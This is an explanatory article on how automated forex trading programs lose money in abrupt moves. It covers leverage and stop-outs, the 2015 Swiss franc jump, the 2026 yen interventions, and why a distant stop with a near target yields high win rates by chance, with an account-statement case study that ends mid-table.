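# How automated forex trading systems fail under abrupt market moves: stop-outs, regime change and model robustness

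## How a program trades currencies with borrowed money

An automated forex trading system is a computer program that chooses and places currency trades without human approval. Forex, short for foreign exchange, is the trading of one country's money for another's. Banks and hedge funds run some of these programs, and individuals run others on home computers with a few thousand dollars in an account. Nearly all of the programs hold positions much larger than the money backing them. This can go well for months in ordinary markets. The large losses tend to come when an exchange rate moves abruptly, or when prices stop behaving as they did in the data used to build and test the program.

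### Quotations, pips and lots

Currencies trade in pairs. In EUR/USD the euro is the base currency, and the price is the number of dollars that one euro costs. A dealer always quotes two prices at once. *Trading Forex* (2010), an investor booklet by the National Futures Association, the self-regulatory body of the US futures industry, gives the example of 1.2170/1.2178. A customer can sell a euro for $1.2170 (the bid) or buy one for $1.2178 (the ask). The gap between them is the spread, and many dealers make their money from it. In the example, the dealer gets a quote of 1.2173/1.2175 from a bank and widens it by $0.0003 on each side for the customer.

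A pip is the usual smallest step in a quoted price, 0.0001 for most pairs and 0.01 for pairs with the Japanese yen, though many platforms now show one more decimal. The customer's spread in the example is therefore 8 pips. Traders measure positions in lots, and a standard lot is 100,000 units of the base currency. On one lot of EUR/USD, a pip is worth 0.0001 × 100,000 = $10, so a trader who buys a lot at 1.2178 and sells it at 1.2188 makes 10 pips, or $100. That trader was "long". A trader who sells first and buys back later is "short" and gains when the euro falls.

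An open position is valued at the price at which its owner could close it now, which for a long position is the bid. Right after buying at 1.2178, with the bid at 1.2170, the trader has a floating loss of $80, meaning a loss on a position that is still open. Every round trip costs the spread, and programs can make many of them. One program, which Avdeenko (2011) ran on eight currency pairs, made 390 trades in eight weeks.

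### Leverage, margin and equity

One lot of euros at 1.2178 costs $121,780. Few private traders have that much, but the broker asks only for a deposit, called the margin, which it sets aside against the position. At a margin of 2%, the rate in the National Futures Association's example, the deposit is $2,435.60. It is a guarantee of good performance and does not pay for any part of the euros. The trader is in effect borrowing dollars to hold euros, so on a position that stays open past the daily cut-off, the trader earns interest on the currency bought and pays interest on the currency sold.

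Leverage is the size of the position divided by the trader's own money behind it. The booklet arrives at 50:1 by dividing by the margin alone, which gives the most that the broker will allow. What decides how long an account survives is the whole of the money in it. Suppose the account holds $5,000 and the program buys one lot. Leverage is then about 24, and since

loss as a share of the account = leverage × percentage move against the position,

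a 1% fall in the euro takes roughly 24% of the account. A fall of 500 pips, a little over 4%, takes all of it.

Equity is the account balance plus the gains and minus the losses on open positions. If the bid drops to 1.2128, 50 pips below the purchase price, the balance stays at $5,000 while equity falls to $4,500. The balance changes only when a position closes, so brokers judge the state of an account by its equity.

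### A market without an exchange

Unlike shares, which mostly trade on exchanges that collect orders in one place, currencies mostly trade through banks and other dealers, who quote prices to customers directly or over electronic platforms. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, counts more than 15 platforms on which a customer can ask several dealers for prices, and more than a dozen non-bank firms that also quote prices (*The FX trade execution landscape*, 2025). Electronic trading made up 59% of currency trading in April 2025. Dealers match more than 80% of customer trades against other customer trades on their own books, so outsiders can't see much of the activity.

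Dealers at the core of the currency market trade with one another, and they have long done much of this on two electronic platforms, EBS and Reuters, where computers also trade. Breedon, Chen and colleagues (2019) distinguish two types of algorithm on EBS in *Judgment Day*, a study of the Swiss franc's jump in January 2015. Hedge funds and similar firms run proprietary algorithms, which look for profitable trades on the firm's own account. Banks mostly run agency algorithms, which carry out orders that customers have already decided on, including programs that automatically liquidate positions. An agency algorithm that splits up a pension fund's order is not an automated trading system in the sense used here, because a person decided on the trade.

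BIS surveys the whole currency market every three years. Turnover averaged $9.5 trillion a day in April 2025, 27% more than in April 2022, according to its *Global FX markets when hedging takes centre stage* (2025). US tariff announcements at the start of the month raised that average by an estimated $1.5 trillion. The preliminary tables in *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025) put the dollar-euro pair at 21.2% of all trading, and trades that originate with private investors at $242 billion a day, or about 2.5%.

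A private trader's program usually sends its orders to a single retail broker rather than to EBS or a bank. The broker often takes the other side of the trade and, as the National Futures Association warns, sets the price at which the order is executed. There is therefore no single market price at a given second. Two programs running identical code through different brokers can see different quotes, and the difference matters most when prices move fast.

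### One pass through the cycle

Every trading system repeats the same few steps. It first reads prices, usually as bars that summarise a minute or an hour by its opening, highest, lowest and closing price. From these it either computes a forecast or directly decides whether to buy, sell, close a position or do nothing.

The timing of this step is easy to get wrong in a simulation. In *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026), the program receives the closing price of one hour and chooses an action. The simulated broker fills the order at the opening price of the next hour, after adding spread and slippage (the difference between the price an order was meant to get and the price it got), then revalues the account at that hour's closing price. The program therefore never trades at the price it based its decision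 on, though on a quiet afternoon the gap is a fraction of a pip.

The program then decides how large a position to take. A common rule bases the size on the acceptable loss and the distance to the exit. If the owner of a $5,000 account is willing to lose 1% on a trade, and the program will exit after a loss of 50 pips, the position should lose $1 per pip, which means trading a tenth of a lot. The loss stays at 1% only if the program actually exits at 50 pips. Avdeenko's program instead divides the account among currency pairs according to how profitable past trades in each pair were and how strongly the pairs move together. It redoes this division every hour or two on average, but can recompute its buy and sell signals up to 100 times a minute.

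The program then sends the order and attaches exit orders. A take-profit order closes the position when the rate reaches a set level in its favour, and a stop-loss order closes it when the rate reaches a set level against it. A trailing stop is a stop-loss whose level follows the rate when it moves in the position's favour and otherwise stays put. On 19 August 2011 Avdeenko's program sold 0.95 of a lot of pounds against dollars at 1.65503, with a take-profit 42 pips lower. It bought the pounds back 14 minutes later at 1.65446 and earned $54.15.

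While a position is open, each new price changes its floating gain or loss, and therefore the account's equity. The program then checks whether any of its rules requires closing the position, and the broker separately checks the margin.

### Where the decision comes from

The oldest and simplest systems make every decision by fixed rules that a person has written. Retail traders call these programs "expert advisors", their name on the MetaTrader platform. A typical one compares the average of the last 10 hourly prices with the average of the last 50 and buys when the short average rises above the long one. Another draws Bollinger bands, lines two standard deviations above and below a 20-period average, and sells when the price touches the upper band. The moving-average rule makes money if price moves continue and the band rule if they reverse, so each depends on an assumption about the market.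 These programs don't learn, although their owners have usually tuned the numbers on past prices. Their one clear advantage is that anyone who reads the code can work out what they will do at any price, including in a crash.

Other systems put a trading rule on top of a forecasting model. Avdeenko's is of this kind. It treats x, a smoothed rate of change of the currency pair, as a quantity that drifts and gets random shocks:

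dx = F(x) dt + G(x) dω

Here F is the drift, dω is a random shock and G sets how large the shocks are. The program estimates F and G from recent prices, updates them as new prices arrive, and uses them to calculate the probability that the trend is upward. A separate trading rule buys if the smoothed price is rising and that probability is above 0.85, and sells if the price is falling and the probability is below 0.15. (The full program also takes votes from other indicators, weighted by how well each has been doing, so in practice this family is not sharply distinct from fixed rules.) Either the forecast or the rule can fail while the other works. Avdeenko describes trades that were entered correctly, then hovered between small gains and losses too small to trigger an exit, until an abrupt move caused a significant loss.

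Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose trades without a separate forecast. The program trades in a simulated market, receives a number called the reward after every step, and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as possible over time. The result is a policy, a function that maps the current situation to an action. In Saidd's system, the situation consists of indicators for the last 24 hours, ten numbers that describe the account, and a list of the actions currently allowed. A neural network estimates the future reward of each action, and the program takes the one with the highest estimate. The ten possible actions are to hold, open a long or a short position, add to a winning position in either direction, add to a losing one in either direction, reduce, close, and reverse. The reward is mostly profit after costs, with small penalties for behavior such as frequent trading and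 a heavy one for a forced liquidation. How such a policy behaves in a crash depends on the crashes in its training data and on the size of the liquidation penalty. Saidd describes the method well but reports results only on the training data, which is no evidence that the policy would make money.

### Three ways a losing position gets closed

Traders say "I got stopped out" about events with different causes. The simplest cause is a stop-loss order, an instruction to close a single position when the exchange rate reaches a set level. The broker normally holds the order, so it still works if the trader's computer is off. The broker closes the position at whatever price is available at that moment, which may be far from the set level if the rate jumps.

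The program includes an emergency closing rule. Avdeenko's closes a position when its floating loss exceeds a preset share of the account, so the price that triggers it depends on the size of the position. The rule works only if the program and its connection are working at that moment. After three such closings in the late summer of 2011, Avdeenko proposed adding a proper stop-loss, with a level that depends on how long the position has been open. In that program, at least, the emergency rule had been a poor substitute for a stop-loss.

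In a margin close-out, also called a stop-out, the broker closes positions based on the state of the whole account, and the trader's program does not control this. The European Union's markets regulator, ESMA (2018), temporarily required brokers to close one or more of a retail client's positions once the money in the account plus open gains and losses fell below half of the initial margin, which it set at 3.33% for the major currency pairs. The measure covered contracts for differences, cash-settled bets on a price that many private Europeans use to trade currencies. Britain has a standing rule with the same 50% threshold, according to the Complaints Commissioner (2025), who reviews complaints against the country's financial regulator. Law360's *Leveraged Trading, Margin Calls And The 'Retail Client'* describes the British duty as closing positions "as soon as market conditions allow", which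 leaves room for a delay when prices are moving fastest.

Suppose the $5,000 account holds one lot of EUR/USD bought at 1.2178, with a stop-loss 50 pips below that price and an emergency rule that acts when the loss reaches 20% of the account. The stop-loss should close the position at 1.2128, for a loss of $500. If it were missing, the emergency rule would act at 1.2078, for a loss of $1,000. If that failed too, the broker would close the position under ESMA's terms near 1.1881, for a loss of about $3,000. In a slow decline, the stop-loss closes the position before the other two are needed.

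Price jumps and regime changes both disrupt this arrangement. In a price jump, the rate moves from one level to another with little or no trading in between, so it can pass all three closing levels before anyone has closed a position. A regime change is a sudden or gradual shift to a period in which prices follow different patterns, so the program keeps opening positions based on relationships that no longer hold.

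## What happens to prices when a currency jumps

Every exit rule in a trading program relies on someone being willing to trade near the last price. Dealers usually are, but when a currency jumps they withdraw for a few seconds or minutes, and the orders that arrive in the meantime trade with whoever is left.

### From the surprise to the fill

On an electronic platform such as EBS, traders' quotes form an order book, which lists how much they will buy or sell at each price. Traders who post quotes provide liquidity, and traders who accept them consume it.

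A jump usually begins with a surprise, such as a central bank announcement, an economic figure or a very large order. A dealer whose old bid is still on the screen may now have to buy euros from someone who has already read the news, at a price that will be too high a second later. The safest response is to cancel the bid, or to lower it and raise the ask until the spread covers the risk. All dealers have the same reason to do this at once, so the order book can empty within seconds.

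Suppose buyers wanted 50 million euros at prices between 1.1990 and 1.2000 Swiss francs before the news. Afterwards the only bids left are for 1 million at 1.1960, 1 million at 1.1850 and 3 million at 1.1700. Someone who now sells 5 million euros takes all three bids, at an average of 1.1782. The rate has fallen by 300 pips and nobody has traded at 1.1900. If a client has a stop-loss at 1.1900, the broker turns it into a market order, an instruction to sell at the best price available, once the bid is at or below that level. The best it can get is 1.1850, and if other sellers are quicker it gets 1.1700. For a long position, then,

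loss = size × (entry price − stop level) + size × (stop level − fill price)

The program's owner chooses the first term. The second is slippage, and nothing in the program limits it.

*Stop-Loss Orders and Price Cascades in Currency Markets* (Osler, 2002) reports that currency traders describe such moves as "gappy". One of its examples is a Deutsche Bank note on 7 March 2002, when the dollar dropped from just under 129.80 yen to 129.40 within seconds.

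A program that makes decisions on hourly bars does nothing until the hour ends. Until then, only the stop-loss held by the broker protects the position. If the broker's suppliers stop sending prices, the program keeps using the last one it received. It then calculates equity from a rate at which nobody will trade, so an emergency closing rule based on equity does not trigger.

The closing order can also fail. A broker may reject it because no one will take the other side, and many orders carry a worst acceptable price. On EBS even market orders carry one, and the platform cancels them when it can't fill them within that limit. The limit prevents a fill at a terrible price during a momentary plunge, but it also leaves the position open if the rate keeps falling. A badly written program may record the position as closed because it sent the order, and then stop managing it.

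### How often currencies move this far

Osler's figures for the dollar-yen rate suggest that abrupt moves are frequent enough to plan for. Since 1990 the standard deviation of the rate's daily changes had been 0.7%, so a move of four standard deviations was 2.8% in a day. Such moves occurred 85 times as often as predicted by a normal distribution, the bell curve that many risk formulas assume. Under that distribution, a rise or fall of that size would occur about once in 63 years of trading, so 85 times as often is about once every nine months. For the account with a leverage of 24 in the previous section, a 2.8% move against the position would wipe out two thirds of the money.

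Exchange rates make large moves more often than a bell curve predicts, a property statisticians call "fat tails". The gap grows with the size of the move. In quotes for dollar-mark, dollar-yen and dollar-pound from January 1996 to April 1998, Osler found that moves beyond three standard deviations occurred 2.5 to 4.7 times as often as predicted, and moves beyond four occurred 24 to 63 times as often. On 7 October 1998 the dollar fell 11% against the yen, a move of nearly 16 standard deviations.

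Part of the explanation is that markets alternate between calm and turbulent periods, and a single standard deviation averages over both. A program that keeps updating its volatility estimate will therefore get some warning of turbulence, but none of a jump that comes out of a calm period. A currency can look very calm while a central bank is holding its exchange rate steady.

News is not always the main cause of currency jumps. Osler cites research that found news was only of secondary importance for the yen's extraordinary volatility in 1998, and Deutsche Bank saw no news behind the drop of March 2002. A program that stops trading around scheduled announcements therefore avoids only some jumps.

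### The Swiss franc on 15 January 2015

From September 2011 the Swiss National Bank (SNB) kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs by promising to buy foreign currency without limit. Its governor repeated the promise on 18 December 2014, and on 12 January 2015 another member of its board called the minimum rate a cornerstone of policy. Two studies of option prices from this period found that traders saw little chance of the policy ending, though a third study put the probability at close to 50%.

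The working paper by Breedon and colleagues gives the timing of events almost to the second (all times are GMT). In the minutes before the announcement, EBS had standing bids for more than 450 million euros, most of them presumably from the SNB. At 9:29:45 these bids disappeared. At 9:30:00 the SNB announced that it was giving up the minimum rate. For the next 44 seconds the price barely moved, which suggests that almost nobody had expected the news. At 9:30:44 the rate fell below 1.20. Both sides of the order book shrank, and a few times during 9:31 there were no bids for several seconds.

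Within minutes a euro cost about 0.85 francs. The euro had fallen 29% against the franc, which is the same move as a 41% rise of the franc against the euro, and reports of the day use either figure. Some quotes elsewhere went as low as 0.5696, according to Euromoney's *Spread-betting poster-child IG in the line of fire post-SNB*. EBS also recorded five trades at 0.0015, but these were typing errors or something similar, and the parties settled them privately.

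Shortly after 9:53, bids for about 4 billion euros appeared. Breedon and colleagues infer that the SNB had returned, since hardly anyone else would have placed orders of that size. The bidder kept changing the price, so very few of the bids led to trades. The bids stayed until 10:52, and by then the worst was over.

A program that used one-minute bars would have received a bar at 9:31:00 that contained 16 seconds of the fall. One that used hourly bars would have received nothing until 10:00. The earliest sign came 59 seconds before the rate broke, when the large bids disappeared from the EBS order book, but a private trader's program normally doesn't receive that data.

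### What the algorithms did

EBS records whether each side of a trade used a keyboard or a direct computer connection, and whether a computer belonged to a bank or to a non-bank firm such as a hedge fund. Breedon and colleagues used these labels to classify trades from 5 to 23 January 2015. The bank computers mostly ran agency algorithms, and the non-bank computers mostly ran proprietary ones. The table gives their results for EUR/CHF.

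| Measure | Period | Humans | Bank algorithms | Non-bank algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of volume, providing liquidity | 5–14 January | 38.8% | 54.1% | 7.1% |
| | 15 January | 68.4% | 25.1% | 6.5% |
| Share of volume, consuming liquidity | 5–14 January | 19.4% | 42.0% | 38.6% |
| | 15 January | 34.9% | 26.7% | 38.4% |
| Median distance of the trade price from the mid-price, in hundredths of a percent, by liquidity provider | 5–14 January | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
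| | 15 January | 0.92 | 1.22 | 1.91 |
| Share of price variance, by liquidity consumer | 5–14 January | 17.4% | 45.0% | 37.6% |
| | 15 January | 1.0% | 90.7% | 8.3% |
| Share of lasting price changes, by liquidity consumer | 5–14 January | 4.4% | 0.3% | 31.5% |
| | 15 January | 69.2% | 18.1% | 0.9% |

Before the event, bank algorithms provided more than half of the liquidity. On the day of the event, their share halved and human traders made up the difference, at narrower spreads than those of the algorithms. The pattern was strongest in the 23 minutes before the large bids returned, when bank algorithms accounted for 55% of the liquidity consumed and over 79% of the franc's rise.

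The last row of the table comes from a statistical model that separates lasting price changes, which it treats as information, from changes that later reverse. Public news accounts for the rest of each row. On 15 January, trades by bank algorithms caused nine tenths of the variance but less than a fifth of the lasting change, so most of the price movement they caused later reversed. Some of the contrast may be an artefact, because this model excludes some of the most extreme price changes.

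The study also examined arbitrage, riskless profit from price differences. A trader can buy euros with francs directly, or buy dollars with francs and then euros with the dollars, and the two routes should cost the same. Before the event, both kinds of algorithm traded in ways that closed gaps between the two prices. In the days after it, gaps were more than ten times as frequent, and no group of traders reacted significantly to them.

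Chaboud and three co-authors had earlier found in *Rise of the Machines* (2014), using data from normal times, that algorithmic trading in currencies went together with fewer arbitrage opportunities and more efficient prices. They also said that algorithms might add to volatility on rare, important occasions. The days before 15 January fit their result well. The same kinds of program seem to improve a calm market and make a crisis worse, so their record in calm months is a poor guide to how they behave in a crisis.

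I would be careful with the word "withdrew", though.

The figures are shares, and total trading in francs was about eight times as large on 15 January as on any of the earlier days. A quarter of that volume is well above half of a normal day's, so bank algorithms probably provided more liquidity than usual in absolute terms, but demand for it grew much faster. The variance measure also assigns each price change to the trader who accepted the offer. If a bank algorithm sold when there were almost no bids, the measure attributes the whole price change to that algorithm, although the lack of bids contributed just as much.

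Many of these algorithms had to sell. Dealer banks had sold their customers options that protected against a stronger franc, and to hedge those options they had to sell euros as the euro fell. Breedon and colleagues estimate that the ten largest dealers could have needed to trade about 4.5 billion euros for every 1% move in EUR/CHF, ten times the bids in the EBS book before the announcement. The bank category also includes systems that only pass on customers' orders, which EBS estimates make up roughly 30% of it.

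The SNB's own orders do not explain why people provided so much of the liquidity. People were also the main net providers in the first 23 minutes, when the SNB apparently stayed out, and excluding its likely trades later in the day did not materially change the result. Breedon and colleagues were more cautious about causes in the version they later published in the *Journal of International Economics*. They concluded that algorithms "appear" to have contributed to the deterioration, and that the SNB helped more by signalling than by trading. Human traders could interpret a huge bid as a sign that the central bank was back, which may be why they steadied the market.

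### One stop-loss, four possible fills

The smallest order on EBS was one million euros, so private traders' programs had to trade through retail brokers that morning, and their results depended heavily on the broker.

A client who buys 100,000 euros at 1.2000 francs with a stop-loss at 1.1900 has a planned loss of 100,000 × 0.0100 = 1,000 francs. According to Euromoney, IG, a large British retail broker, filled the client orders it had bundled together at 0.9250. At that price the loss is 100,000 × 0.2750 = 27,500 francs, of which 26,500 is slippage. The table also shows average fills at two other brokers, FxPro and FXCM, as quoted by Jan Nowak, an IG client, in FX Week's *IG under fire from clients with huge negative balances*.

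| Fill | Price | Loss in francs |
|---|---|---|
| At the stop level | 1.1900 | 1,000 |
| FxPro average | 1.1000 | 10,000 |
| FXCM average | 1.0450 | 15,500 |
| IG bundled orders | 0.9250 | 27,500 |

If the client had risked 1% per trade, the account would have held 100,000 francs and lost 27.5% of it. At 5% per trade, it would have held 20,000 francs and lost more than that. At the 100:1 leverage that IG offered on the franc, the deposit for this position was only 1,200 francs.

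Nowak had placed his stop-loss orders 50 pips below the 1.20 floor. IG filled them at 0.9235 and 0.9217, about 2,700 pips below the stop price, and then asked him for £21,171.

Kieran McKinney, IG's director of investor relations, told FX Week that all of its liquidity providers had switched off, leaving it with nobody to trade with, and that the sudden move had triggered the platform's circuit breakers. Automatic execution stopped, and staff combined clients' orders by hand. McKinney also said that IG had filled some stop-losses very quickly before that. Honouring those fills cost it £12 million, he said, partly because its providers later renegotiated them. IG had stopped offering guaranteed stop-losses on the franc when the floor came in, and its terms promised only its best endeavours.

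The clients answered that other brokers had managed to trade. Euromoney reported that FXCM did about $200 million of business between 1.17 and 1.20 in the first minute, and found that IG had no connection to EBS. IG's compliance department wrote in a letter that IG had traded between 9:32:41 and 9:39:44 to hedge its own exposure before it executed the combined client order. The department also wrote that IG applied "concentration checks", which sent orders above an undisclosed threshold to manual processing. The clients' lawyer said that neither the terms and conditions nor the summary of IG's execution policy mentioned these checks. IG replied that it had been neutral to the franc when the news came, and that all of its hedges closed out exposure from client positions.

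Both sides may be right about liquidity. The EBS data include trades throughout those minutes, so the market as a whole never closed, but IG's suppliers may well have stopped quoting. It is harder to judge whether IG put itself before its clients, because its reported statements do not include the prices it got in those seven minutes. For the owner of a trading program, the broker's connections and its rules for large orders affected the loss far more than the choice of stop level did. With a fill at 0.9250, the loss would have been the same whether the stop was at 1.1900 or 1.1950.

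### The yen in 2026

The yen moved abruptly several times in the summer of 2026, mostly in episodes involving Japanese intervention or the fear of it. In these interventions, the authorities sell dollars and buy yen to strengthen their currency. On 23 July the dollar reached 163.99 yen, its highest in almost 40 years. On 30 July it fell by nearly 5 yen in about 50 minutes, according to a Kyodo News report cited in Xinhua's *Japan intervenes in foreign exchange market to prop up yen* (2026). It dropped from the upper 162 range to the upper 157 range, or about 3%.

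Officials at first declined to comment, though a government source confirmed the intervention to Kyodo. The finance ministry released the exact figures on 9 November in its quarterly data. The authorities bought a record 7,975.6 billion yen on 30 July, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Bought Record 7.9 T. Yen in Forex Intervention July 30* (2026). They bought another 5,552.3 billion on 31 July and 1,871.4 billion on 3 August. Xinhua's *Japan's record single-day yen intervention revealed in official Q3 data* (2026) reports that the 31 July operation was the first joint intervention with the United States in 28 years.

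A program that was long one lot of dollars with $5,000 in the account could have lost up to 500,000 yen, or about $3,200, in the move of 30 July. That would have left roughly $1,800, just above the $1,670 or so at which a broker under ESMA's terms would have had to start closing positions. Still, this jump was milder than the franc's. The price moved an average of ten pips a minute, which is slow enough for most stop-loss orders to trade fairly close to their levels, unless the first minutes were much faster than the rest.

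Intervention was also hard to recognise as it happened. On 2 July the yen jumped for no obvious reason, and traders suspected a rate check (The News International, *Japanese yen surges as traders brace for possible intervention*, 2026). In a rate check, the authorities phone dealers to ask for prices as a warning that they may intervene. The ministry's data list no intervention that day. On 7 August the yen jumped again after a surprisingly weak US jobs report (CNA, *Japan's yen surges after US jobs data, traders wary of intervention risk*, 2026).

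In early September the yen rose sharply again. In *Did Japan Just Intervene Again?*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) answered, "Of course it did". The official figures include no Japanese intervention in September, though they would not cover purchases by the United States. AsiaOne's *Yen hits seven-month high* (2026) attributed the yen's continued rise on 7 September to bets on faster interest rate increases by the Bank of Japan and expectations that Japanese investors would bring money home. On 8 September the dollar briefly fell to the 152 yen range.

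The Bank of Japan raised its rate to 1.25% on 18 September, but the yen weakened at first. News On Japan's *Yen Strengthens Sharply as Intervention Warning Rattles Market* reported that it gained more than 1 yen within minutes late that evening, after a rate check. Speculators had just built up their largest net bet on a stronger yen since July 2025, $9.7 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds face yen volatility as Japan holiday thins trading*. Japanese markets then closed for three days, leaving fewer dealers to absorb any further surprise. By early November the dollar was back in the 158 range, close to where the first intervention had briefly pushed it. A program with enough money to hold its dollars throughout would have lost about 3% on the position since the evening of 30 July, while one that closed at the 8 September low would have lost about 6%.

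## Stop-loss and take-profit levels: frequent small gains against rare large losses

When the franc jumped in 2015, the placement of a client's stop-loss hardly mattered. In ordinary markets, though, a program's stop-loss and take-profit levels largely determine how often it wins and how much it loses on losing trades, whether or not it can forecast anything.

### The win rate that chance produces

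Suppose a program buys a currency whose rate has no drift, meaning that its expected change is zero at every moment. The program places a take-profit order a pips above the entry price and a stop-loss b pips below it. Ignore the spread for now, and assume that the rate moves in small steps, so that both orders fill at their levels. The trade then ends with a gain of a or a loss of b. Choosing when to leave a fair game doesn't make the game favourable, so if w is the chance of a gain, the expected result is

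w × a − (1 − w) × b = 0

and therefore

w = b / (a + b)

With a target 10 pips away and a stop 90 pips away, the program wins 90% of its trades, and each loss cancels the profit from nine wins.

Because of the spread s, a long position starts s pips down. The bid then has to rise by a + s to reach the target but fall by only b − s to reach the stop. The win rate drops to (b − s) / (a + b), and the average result is a loss of exactly s pips for any pair of levels.

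| Target (pips) | Stop (pips) | Win rate, no spread | Win rate, 2-pip spread | Average result with spread | Wins that one loss cancels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 48% | −2 pips | 1 |
| 20 | 80 | 80% | 78% | −2 pips | 4 |
| 10 | 90 | 90% | 88% | −2 pips | 9 |
| 10 | 190 | 95% | 94% | −2 pips | 19 |

All four programs in the table are equally bad, although one of them wins 94% of the time.

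Krause and Fairbank, in *Baseline win rates for neural-network based trading algorithms*, derived the same win rate and tested it on EUR/USD prices for every minute from January 2016 to December 2017. Their simulated program had no intelligence at all. It bought at each of 725,725 data points and sold when the price reached one of two levels, which they varied up to 2.5% either side of the entry price. The win rates followed the formula closely and went well above 80% when the target was near and the stop far away. No combination of levels made significantly more money than buying and holding. The small remaining gap between formula and data came from the fat tails of the returns. (They dropped positions still open at the end of the sample, which probably flatters the win rates a little, since positions with a near target and a distant stop mostly stay open when they are losing.)

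A trend only slightly changes the win rate given by the formula when the target and stop are close to the entry price. Suppose a currency rises by 5% a year, which is a lot for a major pair, and its daily changes have a standard deviation of 0.7%. With target and stop both 50 pips away, a buyer's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 50.8%, because random movement over such short distances is much larger than the drift. Over weeks the drift matters more, and a trend becomes another way to get a high win rate without skill. Krause and Fairbank trained a neural network to forecast whether Amazon's share price would be higher 32 days later. It was right 78% of the time on data it had not seen, but always answering "higher" was right 77% of the time. They advise against publishing any win rate without such a baseline next to it.

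A distant stop also makes skill harder to detect. For the driftless trade without a spread, the average squared result is w × a² + (1 − w) × b² = a × b, so the standard deviation of a trade is √(ab). This is 10 pips when the target and stop are both at 10 pips, and about 44 pips when the target stays at 10 and the stop is at 190. If a program earns 1 pip per trade on average, it takes around 400 trades in the first case and around 7,600 in the second for the average gain to be two standard errors above zero.

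### What a jump past the stop adds

The calculation so far assumes that no loss exceeds b. If the rate sometimes jumps past the stop, and J is the average slippage over all losing trades, the expected result becomes

w × a − (1 − w) × (b + J)

If one losing trade in 20 fills 900 pips beyond its stop, the average slippage per losing trade, J, is 45 pips. With the target of 10 pips and the stop of 90, a program that still wins 90% of its trades then loses 4.5 pips per trade on average, before the spread. Slippage can be larger than 900 pips. The franc client in the previous section, whose stop at 1.1900 was filled at 0.9250, had slippage of 2,650 pips.

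The market may instead compensate traders for bearing the risk of a jump, for example through a slight drift in their favour while no jump occurs. For the trade to be fair again, the win rate has to rise to 135/145, or 93.1%. The program then earns an average of 3.1 pips per trade between jumps. A jump occurs once in 290 trades on average, and its extra loss of 900 pips cancels those gains.

Of all programs trading on these terms, 37% would get through their first 290 trades without a jump. Their owners would have a steadily profitable record, with no sign in it that the expected gain was zero.

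### Avdeenko's program in 2011

Private traders rarely publish detailed records of their programs. Avdeenko's paper is an exception because it includes the account statement. The program, described in the opening section, trades in the direction of the trend it estimates. In 2011 it ran in real time on one-minute bars of eight currency pairs, with an initial deposit of $5,000.

The system set the take-profit distance according to how far the rate typically strayed from its smoothed value, and set the trailing stop similarly. It could hold two positions in the same pair, in either direction. If the first was losing, the system had to wait a set time before opening the second.

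| Period in 2011 | Trades | Profit on closed positions | Floating loss at the end | Floating loss as a share of closed profit | Net profit | Estimated chance of a profitable trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June – 4 August | 390 | $20,569 | $4,750 | 23% | $15,818 | 0.87 |
| 10 August – 13 September | 205 | $10,288 | $1,045 | 10% | $9,243 | 0.78 |
| 19 August – 26 September | 428 | $7,220 | $1,512 | 21% | $5,708 | 0.67 |
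| 3 – 11 October | 49 | $1,480 | $913 | 62% | $567 | 0.81 |

All four periods were profitable, and Avdeenko reports gains of 20% to 35% a week. But the second and third periods overlap by almost four weeks, so they are not separate tests. Every period ended with open losses. The program closed winning positions quickly and let losing ones run, so the profit on closed positions always overstated the account's actual gain. In October, open losses equaled 62% of the closed profit.

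The figures in the last column appear to be estimates from a fitted curve rather than a count of winning trades. Avdeenko compared the distribution of results with a normal distribution and then calculated the probability of a trade without loss. The account statement supports this reading, since only two of its roughly 120 closed GBP/USD trades from August and September lost money. A normal curve describes such results poorly because it is symmetrical, while the results consist of many small gains and a few losses more than twenty times as large.

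### A target 43 pips away and a stop 902 pips away

The program opened the two losing GBP/USD trades, both short positions, at 2:04 a.m. on 20 September 2011. One was for 2.33 lots at 1.56560, with a take-profit at 1.56133, 43 pips away, and a stop-loss at 1.65583, 902 pips away. By the formula, such an order has a probability of 902 / 945, or about 95%, of reaching its target first by chance alone.

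These distances were typical. From early August to late September, GBP/USD targets were nearly always 36 to 44 pips from the entry price, so the automatic adjustment changed them very little. The initial stop was about 900 pips away on practically every order. On a position of 2.33 lots, a loss of 902 pips would have come to roughly $21,000, more than the program earned on closed positions in its best period. A stop that far away offers almost no protection, so in practice it was the emergency closing rule that limited losses.

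The trailing stop pushes the win rate even higher. Once a position had gained a few pips, the program moved the stop from 900 pips away to a level slightly better than the entry price. On the pound trade of 19 August, for example, the stop ended up 0.7 pips better than entry. The trade could then hardly lose, so in practice the target was whatever small gain activated the trailing stop. Some trades also closed at a small profit before reaching any stop or target. I checked 45 of the GBP/USD trades opened in August. Their average gain was 11 pips, and only four reached their original targets. If 11 pips is the effective target, the formula gives a win rate of 98.8% by chance, compared with roughly 98% on the statement.

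Two trades of 11 August illustrate that a winning trade is weak evidence of a good forecast. At 11:39 the program bought 0.20 of a lot of pounds at 1.61923 and, in the same minute, sold 0.20 of a lot at 1.61891. While both positions were open they offset each other, so the program had paid the spread for no net position. It closed the short ten minutes later with a gain of $17.80 and the long six hours later with a gain of $75.80. The statement contains several more such pairs.

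The program also turned losing positions into wins by holding them. On 12 August it sold 0.21 of a lot of pounds at 1.61716. A week later it was selling pounds at 1.65503, so the older position was down 379 pips, or about $795. The program kept the position open, the pound fell back, and on 5 September the trade reached its target and earned $90.51. The win rate counts it as a win and does not reflect the earlier unrealized loss.

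### The losses of 15 and 20 September

On 12 September the program sold euros against Australian dollars twice within nine minutes. The larger position was 1.53 lots at 1.30594, with a target 40 pips away and a stop 905 pips away. The euro then rose 403 pips, and the position closed at 1.34627 on 15 September at 17:16, with a loss of $6,357.

The statement and the second period in the table both begin on 10 August, so they seem to describe the same account. If the account started that period with the $5,000 deposit, its balance on 13 September was about $15,300. The position was worth around $208,000, nearly 14 times the balance, so a 3.1% rise cost about 42% of the balance. The emergency closing rule must have had a very high threshold.

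Both euro positions were still open at the end of the table's second period, when all open losses totaled $1,045. The two positions went on to lose $8,214, equal to 89% of the net profit reported for that period.

The smaller one was still open on 20 September, when most of the other losses occurred.

| Position | Opened | Closed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short EUR/AUD | 12 September, 8:11 | 15 September, 17:16 | $6,357 |
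| Short EUR/AUD | 12 September, 8:20 | 20 September, 12:43 | $1,857 |
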